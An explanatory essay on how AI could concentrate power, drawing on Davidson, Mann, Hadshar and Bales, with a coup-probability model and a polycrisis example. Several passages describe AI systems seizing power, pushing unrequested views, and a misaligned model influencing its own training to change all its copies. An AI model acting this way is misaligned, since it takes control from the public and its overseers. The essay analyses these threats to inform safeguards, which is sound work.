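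Would-be dictators have always needed help from people who could refuse. Davidson made this point to Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, noting that soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal orders and that officials can question a dubious order or carry it out slowly. AI systems trained for "complete obedience" would not resist in these ways.

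South Korea showed how much a leader's power depends on other people's cooperation. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

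A simple model shows the effect of removing such people. If a coup needs the cooperation of n commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, then:

Chance that everyone obeys = 0.9ⁿ

With 50 commanders, the chance is about 0.5%. If AI systems replace 45 of them and always obey, it rises to 59%.

Real commanders watch each other rather than deciding independently, and they tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so coups succeed far more often than the first figure suggests. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike. If its developer had successfully trained it to refuse illegal orders, every copy might refuse at once. That would protect a country better than a divided officer corps, as long as nobody could secretly retrain the model.

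### Mann's four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann divided social power into four kinds: ideological, economic, military and political. They often belong to different people. A popular preacher may have no soldiers, and a general may have little money. AI could affect all four:

| Source of power | What it rests on | How AI could change it | Who would be acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shaping what people believe and value | Chatbots argue for one side in millions of conversations | The developer or campaign that instructs them, or the AI system if it pushes views nobody asked for |
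| Economic | Controlling production and trade | Owners need fewer workers | Mainly the owners |
| Military | Organised force | Drones replace soldiers who could refuse | A commander, or the AI system in the darker ending of *AI 2027* |
| Political | The state's right to make and enforce rules | AI systems replace officials or advise them | A head of state, or the AI system if officials stop checking its advice |

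In *AI 2027*, the AI systems gather all four before they turn on people. An AI system with only one would be much easier to stop. Persuading millions of people doesn't give it an army, and Patel's automated firms could make a lot of money and still have to obey a court.

But people can use one kind of power to get another, and Hadshar thinks AI will make this easier. Today, a billionaire who wants to get more done has to find, train and organise workers, who may object to what the billionaire is doing. With good enough AI, the billionaire could pay for more computers instead. Ordinary people would lose one of their main sources of influence, because nobody would need their labour.

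She also worries about damage to public understanding. Most people don't want a handful of others to rule them, so they would presumably try to prevent it if they noticed it happening. But technology might change too quickly for them to follow, or powerful people might confuse them on purpose. In the future she describes, elections still take place and the public lives well on government payments, but a small group decides everything important.

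The podcast's interviewer objected that big companies already influence politics, and that earlier waves of automation also made some people very rich. Hadshar agreed and said she wouldn't be very concerned about an extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. Her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. Current models are well short of that, though the argument would start to apply before AI had replaced everyone.

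Gaining power through wealth and confusion is slower than a coup, but it may be harder to reverse. A coup has a date and a leader for people to resist, but if power shifts gradually to a few companies over fifteen years, it is much less clear whom to resist, or when.

### Bales's polycrisis

Several AI problems at once could do more damage than the same problems one at a time. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, that these harms will make one another worse, and that together they could become an existential catastrophe. Bales counts permanent dictatorship, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

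The second claim is the most important, and Bales supports it by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes it harder to govern.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, attention and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most influence have less reason to act.
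- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Two AI threats together can cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. For example, an emergency agency that can handle ten serious incidents a month could cope with either seven AI-caused cyberattacks or seven AI accidents a month. If it faced both, four incidents a month would go unhandled, leaving a backlog of 48 after a year.

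Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A small elite could gain lasting control. Competing groups could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody remains in charge. Or an AI system could seize power from a society too weak and divided to resist. The last possibility matters for the capability view because taking over such a society would require less skill, and less still if powerful people had already given AI systems a great deal of authority.

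Bales wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible, and deliberately leaves out most of the reasons for optimism. For example, AI might help defenders more than attackers. Some harms might also reduce others, since a dramatic accident could lead to strict rules that prevent worse harms. We can therefore use the model to see how things could go badly wrong, but not to estimate how likely that is.

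The model is also slow by design. Bales assumes that many governments and companies share power and that people can keep up with the pace of change. Under those assumptions, society would have years to notice the trouble, though it might become steadily worse at responding.

### Can a political route be rapid?

Political power can change hands quickly. Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on January 30, 1933, and 52 days later parliament passed the law that let his government rule without it. It took twelve years and a world war to remove him. Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in 2024 collapsed within hours. Both men already held high office, and the results depended heavily on how many people went along with them.

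An AI system would usually need years to gain political office, unless a government had already filled its offices with AI. Suppose a country replaces 100,000 officials with copies of one model over five years. People can object at every stage, and at first the change is easy to undo. Once it is complete, whoever controls the model could change the behaviour of all 100,000 copies overnight with one update. That could be a person with the right password or, if the model is misaligned and can influence its own training, the model itself.

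Faster technology could also leave people less time to react. Davidson told Gultasli that events might one day move ten times faster than they do now, so a government that took one day to make a decision would fall as far behind as one that takes ten days today. His preferred answer is to give democratic institutions trusted AI advisers and negotiators. That would help them keep up, but it would also put AI systems inside the institutions that are supposed to control AI.

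A government could reduce the risk by using models from several companies and requiring separate branches of the state to approve each update. It would also have to keep enough trained people to do the work without AI. Otherwise, if a court ordered the government to switch off its AI officials, there might be nobody left who knew how to pay pensions.
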